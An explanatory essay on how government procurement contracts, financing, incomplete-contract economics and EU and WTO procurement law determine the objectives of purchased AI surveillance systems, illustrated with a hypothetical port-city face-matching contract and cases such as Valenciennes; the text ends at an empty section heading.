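# How procurement contracts determine the objectives of AI systems governments buy

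## What a government buys and where the system's objective is set

Public procurement is how governments buy goods, works and services from outside firms. They now use it to buy AI systems that sort benefit claims, answer residents' questions, read medical scans or find faces in camera feeds. Few public bodies build such systems themselves, and many buy them abroad, so the contract is often a government's strongest means of influencing what the system does. A system's objective is what it is built and set to achieve, which can differ from the buyer's purpose. For example, a police force may want fewer robberies but receive software that finds faces resembling those in a list of photographs.

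Much of the public evidence on these purchases concerns surveillance technology, where the sums are large and researchers and journalists have looked for the deals. In a hypothetical example, a port city wants camera software that matches passers-by against a police watch list. The cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, of which 200, or one in 5,000, belong to people on the list. The city signs a five-year contract with a foreign supplier for 10 million a year, 50 million in all.

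### The parties

Only the city and one firm sign that contract, but other parties shape it. The body that pays may not be the one that uses the system. In the port city, the council pays, perhaps with money from a ministry, and the police operate the cameras. The supplier is the firm that signs the contract, and the developer is the organisation that builds or trains the AI model. Sometimes one firm is both, but the supplier can also be a reseller that licenses the model from its developer and adds cameras and installation. The economic study *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) notes that private firms often act as local intermediaries from which a government buys the imported product. If the port city buys through a reseller, it may have no contract with the developer. Any promise about how the developer trained the model is then only as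 reliable as the reseller's own agreement with that developer.

When the buyer cannot pay up front, a lender finances the purchase. In an illustration from Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), China Eximbank, a state bank, lends $250 million on condition that the government buys its cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes Chinese state-backed finance that requires the borrower to use Chinese suppliers. Such a loan can determine the supplier before the government has written down what it needs. These loans also tend to cover a whole system. According to CIPESA, an African digital-policy organisation, Chinese firms typically sell cameras, software, data analysis, training and ongoing technical support as one package.

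Finally, the state from which the supplier exports can stop a sale, whatever the buyer and supplier have agreed. Firms in the European Union need a licence to export certain cyber-surveillance equipment, though refusals are rare. In 2024, member states received 320 applications for such exports and issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Some 233 of the applications concerned systems for intercepting telecommunications, so the figures are better evidence about phone tapping than about cameras.

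### The size of the trade

The port city's supplier could come from any of several dozen countries. In the newest count by supplier country, Beraja and colleagues found 1,636 surveillance-AI deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. They collected references to deals from company websites and news reports, used software to identify the exporter, importer and year, and had research assistants check the entries. China led with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215, and the other 34 exporters accounted for about 72% of the total. Among "smart city" deals, which cover city-wide networks of cameras and sensors, China had 158 and Germany 124. China also buys these systems. In one of the German deals, Bosch supplied security systems for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

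The count gives a contract for one neighbourhood the same weight as one for a national network, includes sales between private firms, and stops in 2021. It also depends on what firms choose to announce, and American firms might not announce sales to autocracies. The economists reran their comparisons without the United States and got very similar results.

China's share looks much larger when measured by money or goods instead of deals, at least in some regions. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* puts China's share of Africa's surveillance-technology imports in 2023 at 51%, against 22% for the European Union and 3–5% for the United States. These shares are based on customs codes, which capture cameras and servers better than software. Researchers at the UK's Institute of Development Studies found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion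 on facial recognition and car tracking, most of it on Chinese products, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million (roughly $350 per person in a population of about 1.3 million) and Kenya $219 million. The true total is certainly higher, since there were no figures for two of the 11 countries and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete.

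CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* counted 73 Huawei "Safe City" agreements in 52 countries, a figure that is still cited. It covers one firm, uses sources up to September 2019, and includes memoranda of understanding as well as signed contracts. Later counts are broader. Greitens (2020) found Chinese surveillance and public-security platforms, from all firms, in at least 80 countries. Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* included every supplier and found that 97 of 179 countries used AI and big-data tools for public surveillance, up from 75 of 176 in the 2019 edition. Only the two Feldstein figures are comparable, so the sequence of 52, 80 and 97 countries doesn't show growth. Feldstein's *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022) classed 52 of the 97 countries, more than half, as democracies.

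Sellers specialise to some degree. An earlier Institute of Development Studies study of five African countries, from 2023, found that Chinese companies dominated cameras in public spaces, American and British ones social-media surveillance, and German, Italian and Israeli ones software for breaking into phones. But Egypt bought its safe-city package from the American firm Honeywell, according to the institute's *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*. Japan's NEC was the largest non-Chinese supplier in the 2019 index, with customers in 14 countries to Huawei's 50, and Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought* also lists IBM and Cisco among the leaders. Peterson and Hoffman (2022) add Russia and South Korea to the sellers, and observe that American companies are particularly important as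 makers of the underlying hardware, so a system's parts may not all come from the seller's country. Rich cities also look abroad for suppliers. New York's police backed away in October 2026 from a planned contract of about $750,000 with the Israeli company Cognyte for tracking mobile phones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Following protest*.

### The stages of a purchase

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, describe the usual course of a public purchase, from assessing the need to monitoring the system in use. For the port city, it would go roughly as follows. The city first asks whether it needs face matching at all, or would do better with more officers on the quays. Refusing costs least at this stage. Of the five countries in the 2023 African study, only Malawi turned down the Chinese safe-city package. If the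 city goes ahead, it publishes a tender, which states its requirements and invites offers. It compares the offers, awards the contract to one bidder and signs. Before it pays, it runs an acceptance test to check that the system meets the requirements. Operation then takes up most of the five years, with the supplier maintaining and updating the software and the city ideally checking how it performs. At the end, the city renews the contract or leaves.

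The award matters most for bargaining. Before it, several firms want the city's money; after it, the city deals with one.

Many purchases skip a stage. A government whose loan names the supplier has little use for a competitive tender. In the United States, many state and local bodies use cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others adopt the finished contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) notes that this saves effort and binds many jurisdictions to the same terms, and that some state contracts for AI run for a decade or more. The median value of the state contracts its analysts examined was about $1 million. If the port city's 50 million is in dollars, its purchase would be very large by that standard and modest next to Nigeria's.

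### Six places that fix the objective

People in several firms and offices together set the objective of a face-matching system through choices they make in six places. No line of the system's code specifies the goal of reducing crime.

The developer begins with data and labels. For face matching, the data are photographs, often millions of them, and the labels record which photographs show the same person. In a system that forecasts crime, the label may be a past arrest. An arrest is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the buyer cares about, and software that learns from arrests will forecast where police make them. The developer controls the data and labels almost entirely, and has usually assembled the data before the port city considers buying anything. Any gaps in the data affect the product the city buys. China Observers cites MIT Media Lab research in which facial recognition often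 failed to distinguish non-white faces accurately, and suggests that Chinese firms have moved into African markets partly to get better training data.

Training turns the data into a model. The developer picks a numerical measure of success and repeatedly adjusts the model to improve it. A face matcher learns to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, and the training rule favours similar lists for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, then goes through further training that favours answers that human raters or other software score highly. The developer controls this stage too, although a very large buyer can sometimes pay for extra training on its own data. A single city normally uses the model as the developer trained it.

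The buyer can change how the system behaves by setting its threshold. When a camera captures a face, the software compares the numbers representing that face with those for each photograph on the watch list, and raises an alert if a similarity score is above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the 200 people the port city's police are looking for, but also flags more of the other 999,800. Other settings matter as much: which cameras run the matching, how long the system keeps images, and above all whose photographs are on the list. The police formally make these choices, but the supplier's engineers install the system with a default threshold, which may stay in place unless the contract requires someone to choose a different one.

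A system that includes a language model can also be given standing instructions, a fixed text that the model receives before every request. Suppose the supplier later adds an assistant that writes up each alert for the officer on duty. The instructions might be to present each match as a lead to check, or to put the suspect's name and record in the first line, and officers could well act differently depending on which is used. The developer, reseller and buyer can each write these instructions, and the developer's usually prevail when they conflict.

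Permitted-use terms govern what people do with the software more than the software itself. The same matcher can search for a lost child or for everyone who attended a demonstration, and nothing in the model separates the two uses. The supplier's side usually drafts these terms in a usage policy, and a reseller passes on whatever the developer requires. The buyer can add its own limits, such as allowing searches only for serious crimes. If the port city did so, it would have to enforce those limits against its own police.

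Payment measures shape the supplier's incentives. If the city pays its 10 million a year whenever 99% of the cameras are online, the supplier can earn the full price with a matcher that never recognises anybody. If the city pays per alert, the supplier earns more when the matching threshold is low. Payment measures are where the buyer has the most control, because it writes the tender and holds the money, though a buyer using a tied loan may have less control.

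When a tender leaves out one of these matters, the supplier or developer generally decides it. Abbasi and colleagues argue this about how officials work with a system, such as whether they can override a recommendation, but their argument is conceptual and has not been tested on real purchases. Such omissions appear to be common. In AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found that 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. The share of provisions is a crude measure, since one well-drafted clause can achieve as much as twenty others, and surveillance contracts, which governments often keep secret, may be better or worse than these. Judging by these figures, though, contracts leave a good deal to whoever holds the residual control right, the right to decide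 whatever the contract leaves open.

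## Deciding what the contract fixes and who decides the rest

The port city cannot write a contract that leaves its supplier nothing to decide, because no contract can cover everything that might happen in five years. The two sides will not foresee some events, and there are too many foreseeable ones to list, such as a new privacy law, a new make of camera, or a winter in which half the passers-by wear masks. Both sides may also know something that neither can prove to a court, such as how much care the supplier's engineers take. Economists call such matters unverifiable, and promises about them are hard to enforce however well the lawyers word them. An incomplete contract is one that does not settle what happens in every situation, and in practice nearly every contract is incomplete.

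### Who decides what the contract leaves out

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguished the specific rights listed in a contract from the residual rights, which are all the others, and argued that an asset's owner holds the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then finds that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the press decides whether it happens and can charge accordingly.

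In the port city, the matching model plays the role of the press. The city may own the cameras and the servers, but it only licenses the model, so the supplier, or the developer behind it, decides whatever the contract leaves open about retraining or replacing the model. Where listing every right would cost too much, Grossman and Hart propose that one side buy all the residual rights by buying the asset. A city can't buy the developer, so it has to name each right it wants in the contract and do without the others.

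*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to exclude other people from an asset, and shows how that power affects what those people are willing to invest. In the paper's example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects 120, and learns the cuisine.

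The same arithmetic applies to a city that buys through a reseller. Suppose the port city could gain 240 from better police work by spending 100 on training officers and cleaning up its watch list for this one system. If only the reseller can cut off access, an even split leaves the city 120, so the spending is worthwhile. If the developer can cut off access too, a three-way split leaves the city 80, which is less than it spent. This result depends on Hart and Moore's assumption that the parties can't sign a long-term contract, so a firm promise of access for five years would remove much of the problem, at least until renewal.

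### Why a private supplier cuts too far

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how a private contractor uses residual control, with prisons as the main case. A government pays a fixed price for a basic service. After signing, the person who runs the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Both are measured in money, so one more unit of effort costs 1. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but lowers the value of the service to the government by *b(e)*. Quality improvement adds *β(i)*, net of the cost of providing the improvement. The contract cannot specify either kind of effort, and it is vague enough that neither change breaches it.

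If the two sides could contract on everything, they would choose *e* and *i* to maximise their joint gain:

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*

They would keep adding cost-cutting effort until the last unit saved only 1 more than it lost in quality, so that *c′(e) − b′(e)* = 1, where *c′(e)* is the extra saving from a little more effort and *b′(e)* the extra loss of quality. This is the first-best, the outcome with no contracting problem.

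A private contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps all of the savings, *c(e)*, and bears none of the resulting loss of quality, *b(e)*. It gets paid for a quality improvement only if the government agrees to pay more, and under the theory's assumptions, the two then split the gain evenly. The contractor therefore maximises *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The employee bargains over the net gain, *c(e) − b(e) + β(i)*, and so takes the damage to quality into account, but receives only a fraction λ/2 of that gain, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how hard the employee is to replace. The table compares the three conditions. Its last two columns add an invented example in which *c(e)* = 2√*e* and *b(e)* = *e*, in millions, and the employee is irreplaceable (λ = 1).

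| Arrangement | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort | *e* in the example | Joint gain from cost-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | *c′(e) − b′(e)* = 1 | *β′(i)* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Private contractor | *c′(e)* = 1 | ½*β′(i)* = 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(*c′(e) − b′(e)*) = 1 | (λ/2)*β′(i)* = 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The private contractor's condition omits the term *b′(e)*, so the contractor ignores the quality lost through cost cutting and cuts too much. In the example, the contractor spends 1 million of effort to save 2 million and makes 1 million, but the government loses 1 million in quality, so together they gain nothing. The public employee cuts costs too little. Both put less than the first-best effort into improving quality, and the employee puts in less than the contractor unless the employee is irreplaceable. In this theory, private provision is therefore always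 cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse.

Suppose the port city's supplier replaces the matching model with a smaller one that needs fewer servers, spending 1 million on the change to save 2 million a year. Face matching still runs on 99% of the cameras, as the contract requires. But the false positive rate, the share of people not on the watch list whom the software flags, rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. With 1,000,000 faces a day, that makes about 1,000 more false alerts a day. If each takes an officer two minutes, the police lose about 33 hours a day. At 80 an hour, that costs roughly 1 million a year, none of which the supplier pays.

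The city's position is worse than the theory assumes in two respects. The theory assumes that both sides can see the drop in quality even if a court cannot, but a city that never measures false alerts may not notice the swap and so has no reason to complain. The theory also assumes that the government cares about everyone affected, but a police force might give little weight to the part of *b(e)* that falls on people officers stop by mistake, or gladly accept it in return for a lower price.

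The evidence on prisons fits the theory but is thin. Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mostly because of lower labour costs. Tennessee found 214 injuries in one private prison over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 in two public ones, but it compared only three prisons and thought that differences in reporting might explain some of the gap. The contracts are perhaps more instructive. A 1990 contract for a Nashville prison relied heavily on a professional association's standards, which mostly require a prison to have written rules on a subject without specifying what they should contain. A clause requiring an AI supplier to maintain a "responsible AI policy" has the same weakness.

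Hart and colleagues see a stronger case for private contracting in weapons. Cost-cutting could do serious damage there too, but the buyer can set precise performance requirements, and private firms have stronger reasons to innovate. They see a weaker case in foreign policy, where the government's wishes change unpredictably and a private contractor could charge for every change. Face-matching software seems closer to a weapon, because the city can measure how often it errs. Choosing whom to put on the watch list is closer to foreign policy, and the city should keep that decision.

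### Hold-up

Foreign policy is an extreme case of hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence after signing to extract a better price or terms. Suppose the national police change the format of their watch list in the second year, and the port city's software has to be updated to match. The change costs the supplier 1 million. Any rival would charge 4 million, because it would have to replace much of the system. The city would pay the supplier up to 4 million, and the supplier would accept anything above 1 million, so they have 3 million to divide. If they split it evenly, the price is 2.5 million, which is the supplier's cost plus 1.5 million.

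The city could instead have asked every bidder, before the award, to price changes of this kind at cost plus 10%. It would then have paid 1.1 million, saving 1.4 million. A bidder who demanded 2.5 million at that stage would have risked losing a contract worth 50 million.

Some of that saving may be an illusion, because a bidder who expects to make 1.5 million on the change can afford to bid about that much less at the start, so the city pays roughly the same in total. But this requires bidders to foresee the change and to have enough money to lower their opening price for profits that may come years later. Such bidding also favours the bidder most willing to exploit the city afterwards. A city that expects to be held up may also invest less in training and integration that would have made the system work better. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a similar case,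 in which a power plant would save on transport by building beside a coal mine but builds at an equal distance from several mines so that no one of them can dictate terms.

A price agreed in advance may also cause less resentment. Hart reports an experiment with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in which students played buyers and sellers. The seller's cost was usually 10 but occasionally 16. The buyer chose between a contract that fixed the price, typically near 10, and one that let the buyer pick a price up to 16 later. After the trade, the seller could pay a small sum to impose a large loss on the buyer. Sellers often did this under the flexible contract when costs were low, although buyers offered more than 10. They rarely did it under the fixed price, and buyers made more money, even though no trade took place when the cost was 16. Laboratory stakes are small, and a software firm's board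 may be less easily offended than a student. Still, the result is a reason to fix the price of changes while several firms are competing, with a procedure for reopening it if the true cost turns out much higher.

Changes also cost money that neither side gets to keep. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) studied highway paving contracts, which the parties often renegotiate once work has begun. They estimated that adaptation costs, broadly the cost of renegotiating and adjusting to changes, were 7.5–14% of the winning bid. Bidders expect these costs and include them in their prices, so the buyer pays for bad planning from the start. The distortions from bidders' private information and local market power were much smaller. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI contracts, where adaptation costs could be higher or lower. Changing software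 doesn't require bringing heavy equipment back to a site, but software probably changes more often than a road.

How the city picks its supplier also matters. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. It suggests that auctions may do badly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and there are few bidders, partly because auctions discourage the buyer and contractor from talking during the design stage. The port city could talk to several suppliers about likely changes before it writes the tender.

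### An objection from economic theory

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that gaps in a contract, which the theory so far assumes cause harm, often need not do so when the parties are fully rational. The parties ultimately care about their payoffs, and they can list possible payoffs without knowing which events will produce them. When an event occurs, a procedure written into the contract leads both sides to fill in the details truthfully. Maskin and Tirole proved that this works in the kind of buyer-and-seller case the theory usually studies if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, or if they can renegotiate but are averse to risk.

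Hart describes such a procedure for a coal mine, and it also applies to the watch-list change. Suppose the contract price is the supplier's reported cost plus a fixed margin, and the supplier reports 3 million when the true cost is 1 million. The city may challenge the report and name 1 million instead. The supplier then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered the work at 2 million, halfway between the two figures. If it accepts, it has shown that its cost was below 3 million, and the city collects the fine. If it refuses, the city pays a fine as well. A supplier whose true cost is 1 million would accept, so overstating its cost would lose it money. A supplier whose true cost is 3 million would refuse, so the city would lose money by challenging an honest report. Both sides therefore do best by being honest, and neither needs to own anything for the procedure to work.

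Hart and Moore (1998) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a theory meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Hart later summarised the reply as showing that the original conclusions return if the parties don't mind risk, cannot bring in a third party to collect fines, and can always renegotiate. He admits he is not comfortable with these assumptions. More tellingly, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no real contract that used such a procedure, and he concluded that people are not rational in the way the objection requires.

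The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter in reality, and they don't propose their procedures for practical use. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin says he values the theory's findings, though he disputes some of its foundations. The objection also fits the port city poorly, because a city whose police rely on a system can hardly promise never to renegotiate. But buyers can use Maskin and Tirole's idea of fixing results without trying to foresee causes. The port city can require whatever software is running to stay within a maximum false positive rate and find a minimum share of listed people, both measured on an agreed test, without having to predict that its supplier will install a smaller model.

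### Contracts and reward functions

Developers meet a similar difficulty before the city signs anything. Some AI systems learn by maximising a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a reward function with a contract, since a designer's reward function differs from what people value much as a contract differs from what the parties want from each other. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) likens a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract, one that falls short of the ideal of covering every contingency. Just as a supplier can save money in ways the contract doesn't forbid, a system can earn a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. The port city's matcher learned from labelled photographs and a training rule, not from rewards, but the comparison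 still applies. If those photographs were all taken in good light, the matcher could score well in training and fail on the quays at night.

The comparison with contracts between people fails when a case arises that the instructions don't cover. Contracts between people rest on what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a supporting external structure. A judge can ask what the parties would reasonably have meant, and a firm that exploits every loophole may lose customers. A face matcher can't draw on that structure, and nobody can sue it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on building AI that can use the structure to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. Language models already do some of this when they work out what a loosely worded request means, but the buyer has no guarantee that they will do it reliably. The comparison also fails for hold-up, because a face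 matcher doesn't bargain.

The port city therefore relies on two incomplete instructions to govern how its cameras behave: its contract with the supplier, and the developer's training rule. A court can fill a gap in the contract, but its ruling does not change the software. A clause requiring the matcher to "treat all residents fairly" does not affect any alert until somebody turns it into a measurement and the developer changes the model to meet it.

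### Sorting the terms

For each matter in the contract, the buyer can ask whether a court could verify it and whether it is likely to change. The buyer should fix what can be verified, which in the port city's case includes the number of cameras, the price of changes, and error rates on an agreed set of photographs.

The buyer should name who decides matters it cannot verify or foresee. For instance, the supplier might need written approval from a named city official before it replaces the matching model, with silence counting as refusal. But a supplier that must ask permission has less reason to look for improvements, like the public employee in Hart and colleagues' theory, and waiting for approval delays urgent repairs. The city might therefore require approval only for changes that could affect accuracy, and let the supplier install security fixes at once.

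The system's performance can decline without anyone breaking a promise, because cameras age, the watch list grows, and the people passing through the port change. The city should therefore repeat its acceptance test at set intervals and after every new version, and reduce the payment when results fall below the agreed level. If the reduction equals the city's loss from the worse performance, the supplier bears that loss, *b(e)*, itself, and its most profitable choice of *e* is the first-best one.

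Replacing a system's model calls for an error limit, a named person to approve the change, and a test afterwards. These safeguards also need an official who will act on the results. In the 1990s Esmor, a private firm running an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, failed to train its guards as its contract required. The US immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the contract, and in June 1995 the detainees rioted.

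## Finding which rules apply to the purchase

The port city has to find out which law governs the purchase before it can write an error limit or a price for later changes into its contract. Procurement law determines how the city may choose its supplier, how far they may change the contract afterwards, and who can sue the city over either. Some ways of acquiring AI fall partly or wholly outside that law, and a city that uses one of them may end up with the supplier's standard terms without negotiating.

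### What the law requires of an ordinary purchase

The rules with the widest reach are in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. It binds only the WTO members that have joined, such as the EU, the United States, Japan and Israel. Neither China nor any African country has joined. Each party lists the public bodies and types of purchase that the agreement covers, and purchases below a minimum value are exempt. A buyer under the agreement must publish its requirements and its criteria for choosing a winner, treat bidders from other member countries as it treats domestic ones, and answer to an independent body if a losing bidder complains. The buyer may not change a contract after the award to evade these duties.

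The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, applies the same principles in more detail. It covers a city's purchase of goods or services once the contract is worth a little over €200,000. After choosing a winner, the city normally must wait at least ten days before signing, so that a losing bidder can ask a court or review body to stop the award. In the United States, a 1984 law requires federal agencies to hold full and open competitions, with some exceptions. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, and this often freezes the contract for up to 100 days while the office decides. American states and cities have their own procurement laws.

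The limits on later changes matter for software, which rarely stays the same for five years. Under the EU directive, a substantial change requires a new tender. A change is substantial if, for example, it widens the contract considerably or would have attracted other bidders if it had been in the original tender. Suppose the port city is in the EU and buys a matcher for its watch list. If the city wants, in the third year, software that can trace any passer-by through a month of recordings, it will probably have to hold a new tender.

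Two exceptions in the directive bear on hold-up. A change needs no new tender if the original contract provides for it in clear and precise terms, so having bidders price later changes before the award also makes those changes easier for the city to defend in court. The second exception lets a city buy extra goods or services from its existing supplier without a new tender when switching would be technically or economically impossible and would cause serious inconvenience or duplicate much of the cost. Each addition can be worth up to half the original contract, or 25 million on a contract of 50 million. These rules protect other bidders much better than they protect the city. The second exception applies when the buyer is dependent on its supplier, so the city could probably pay 2.5 million for the watch-list update lawfully without a tender.

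### What a foreign bidder can claim

A supplier's rights depend heavily on where it comes from. Kolin, a Turkish construction company, went to court over the award of a contract to upgrade a railway between two Croatian towns, and the Croatian court asked the EU's highest court when a buyer may let bidders correct their bids after the deadline. The EU court declined to answer. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-652/22* (2024), firms from countries that, like Turkey, have no procurement agreement with the EU cannot use the EU's rules to claim equal treatment with European bidders. The buyer decides for itself whether to admit such a firm.

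China is in the same position as Turkey. The law firm Gruia Dufaut interprets the Kolin ruling and a later one, on the Chinese train maker CRRC Qingdao Sifang, to mean that firms from these countries have no secured access under the general directive either. A French port could therefore turn away a Chinese supplier that bids directly, while Japan's NEC could insist on equal treatment for any purchase that the WTO agreement covers. But the ruling concerns the bidder, so if a French reseller offers the same Chinese software, it has a European bidder's rights, and the buyer needs another ground for refusing, such as a security requirement in the tender.

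The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *The Court of Justice decidedly jumps on the procurement protectionism bandwagon*, criticised the ruling as a source of legal uncertainty and as protectionist, because it comes close to a complete ban on such bidders. *Bordering the irresponsible*, Sanchez-Graells's later comment on the Commission's guidance, argued that member states could have kept meeting basic standards for these bidders under international and national law, such as setting the conditions in advance and allowing access to review. This seems right, and it matters for buyers too, because published criteria and the threat of a lawsuit also restrain officials who want to favour a foreign supplier. The ruling does not stop a city from choosing a Chinese one.

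The rules may soon change. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the three main directives with one regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also cut award procedures from five to three, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. Buyers could favour EU suppliers in specified cases and exclude bids from countries that offer no reciprocal access. The Act would not impose a general "buy European" rule (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026, *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'*), but separate laws for particular sectors could require a preference.

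One such law may be the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. Member states would have to assess how far their public services depend on foreign providers. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes four levels of sensitivity that would guide what they buy. The draft also has criteria for whether a cloud service is safe enough from foreign control. If the port city's matching ran on the supplier's servers, these criteria could decide who may bid. The law firm Eubelius complains in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that the draft adds to an already complex patchwork of rules. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve both acts, so for now a city's tender falls under the 2014 rules and the Kolin ruling.

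### Security exemptions and small purchases

All these systems let governments set aside the ordinary rules for security reasons. The WTO agreement has an exception for purchases that are indispensable for national security, the EU treaties let a member state protect its essential security interests, and American agencies may restrict competition when an open tender would compromise national security. Face matching for the police is hard to classify as either ordinary policing or national security. The EU's courts read such exceptions narrowly and expect the state to show that it needs them, but a supplier can challenge the claim only if it knows about the purchase.

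The public may learn very little about a purchase. In early 2019, Serbian officials announced a thousand cameras for Belgrade that could recognise faces and number plates. When the SHARE Foundation, a local group, asked for the procurement papers, the interior ministry replied that all of them were confidential, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep*. Whatever the ministry's legal grounds, nobody outside could check the criteria or the price.

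Small purchases escape scrutiny because they look harmless. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities, and compared their answers with the cities' handbooks, policies and contract templates. A full competition gave employees several chances to ask about a system's data and errors, but many AI tools never went through one. Below a certain price, which varies between cities, employees could buy what they liked with a government purchasing card.

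A procurement director told the researchers that these limits exist to triage risk, and that dollar value determines which projects count as riskiest. Price is a poor proxy for risk in AI purchases. One city ran a trial of generative AI that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. An IT director in that city said his department often learned of cheap purchases only after they were made.

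Cooperative purchasing causes a similar problem for more expensive purchases, because a city that joins an existing contract often doesn't renegotiate its terms. Three of the seven cities had changed their procurement for AI, mainly by adding vendor questions and contract clauses, but those changes missed tools bought with a purchasing card or through another government's contract. Three cities had set up a separate AI review, which can catch such tools if employees are required to request a review.

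Even a full procurement did not always produce a good contract. Employees in several cities regretted terms they had agreed to before seeing the system work, and one city that couldn't reach its vendor found that its contract allowed five support calls. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, large cities are over-represented, and no vendors took part. Employees in the smaller cities tended to feel less prepared, so procurement across the country is probably worse than in this sample. The seven cities differed a lot, though, and at least one sent everything that involved a company, including gifts, through central review.

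### Gifts

Johnson and colleagues describe how New Orleans received predictive-policing software from the American firm Palantir as a "philanthropic gift". The EU directive covers only contracts in which the buyer gives something of value in return. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a contract for which the supplier charges nothing does not meet this condition, even if the supplier expects to gain references or new customers from it. A gift can therefore involve no tender, no published criteria and no losing bidders.

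The best-documented gift is Huawei's to Valenciennes, a city in northern France. In 2017 the company gave the city 240 cameras that could recognise faces, worth €2 million in total. France did not generally permit facial recognition, and any use of it needed prior approval from the data protection regulator, the CNIL. City officials promised to leave the function off. Privacy International's *Huawei in Valenciennes* describes what happened next, based largely on documents, including the contract, that the campaign group obtained through a freedom of information request.

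The contract is unusually explicit that Huawei wanted to adapt this system to the technical and administrative constraints of French local government, "with the perspective of its sale and deployment in France". According to the contract, Huawei had installed it in many cities in China and abroad but not yet in French towns. Valenciennes was a trial site and a showroom. The city started from what Huawei had to offer, and no rival could object. In a tender, it would have started from its own needs and asked several firms how they would meet them.

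The city installed the cameras without first assessing their effect on residents' privacy. When Privacy International asked, the cameras were already running and the assessment was still under way. By then, a finding that the cameras were excessive would have meant taking them down, and the city could no longer use the assessment to compare suppliers. To show that facial recognition was off, the city invited an independent expert and a representative of the CNIL to check. They could confirm the settings on the day they visited, but someone could change them afterwards. The cameras also had other automatic functions, such as detecting loitering and abandoned objects and distinguishing people from vehicles.

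The CNIL then issued a warning to the city, judging its use of the cameras disproportionate. The cameras filmed private spaces and captured number plates, which the city had no power to do, and residents had trouble obtaining their own data. The warning concerned what the cameras did openly, so leaving face recognition off had not made the system lawful.

Shortly afterwards, four months after the city had answered Privacy International, the mayor announced that the partnership was over. Huawei had ended it because it had decided to leave the European market, and its technicians would no longer maintain the system. Privacy International, which campaigns for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, expected the cameras to become obsolete. The contract and the city's own answers show that Valenciennes took on a legal problem and a maintenance problem in return for free equipment.

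If a company offers the port city free cameras, the city could value them at their market price and follow the procedure that price would require. For the Valenciennes cameras, that would have meant a full EU tender, since €2 million is more than nine times the minimum value that requires one. Free equipment is also an extreme form of introductory pricing, in which the supplier hopes to earn money later.

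### Additions to software the city already has

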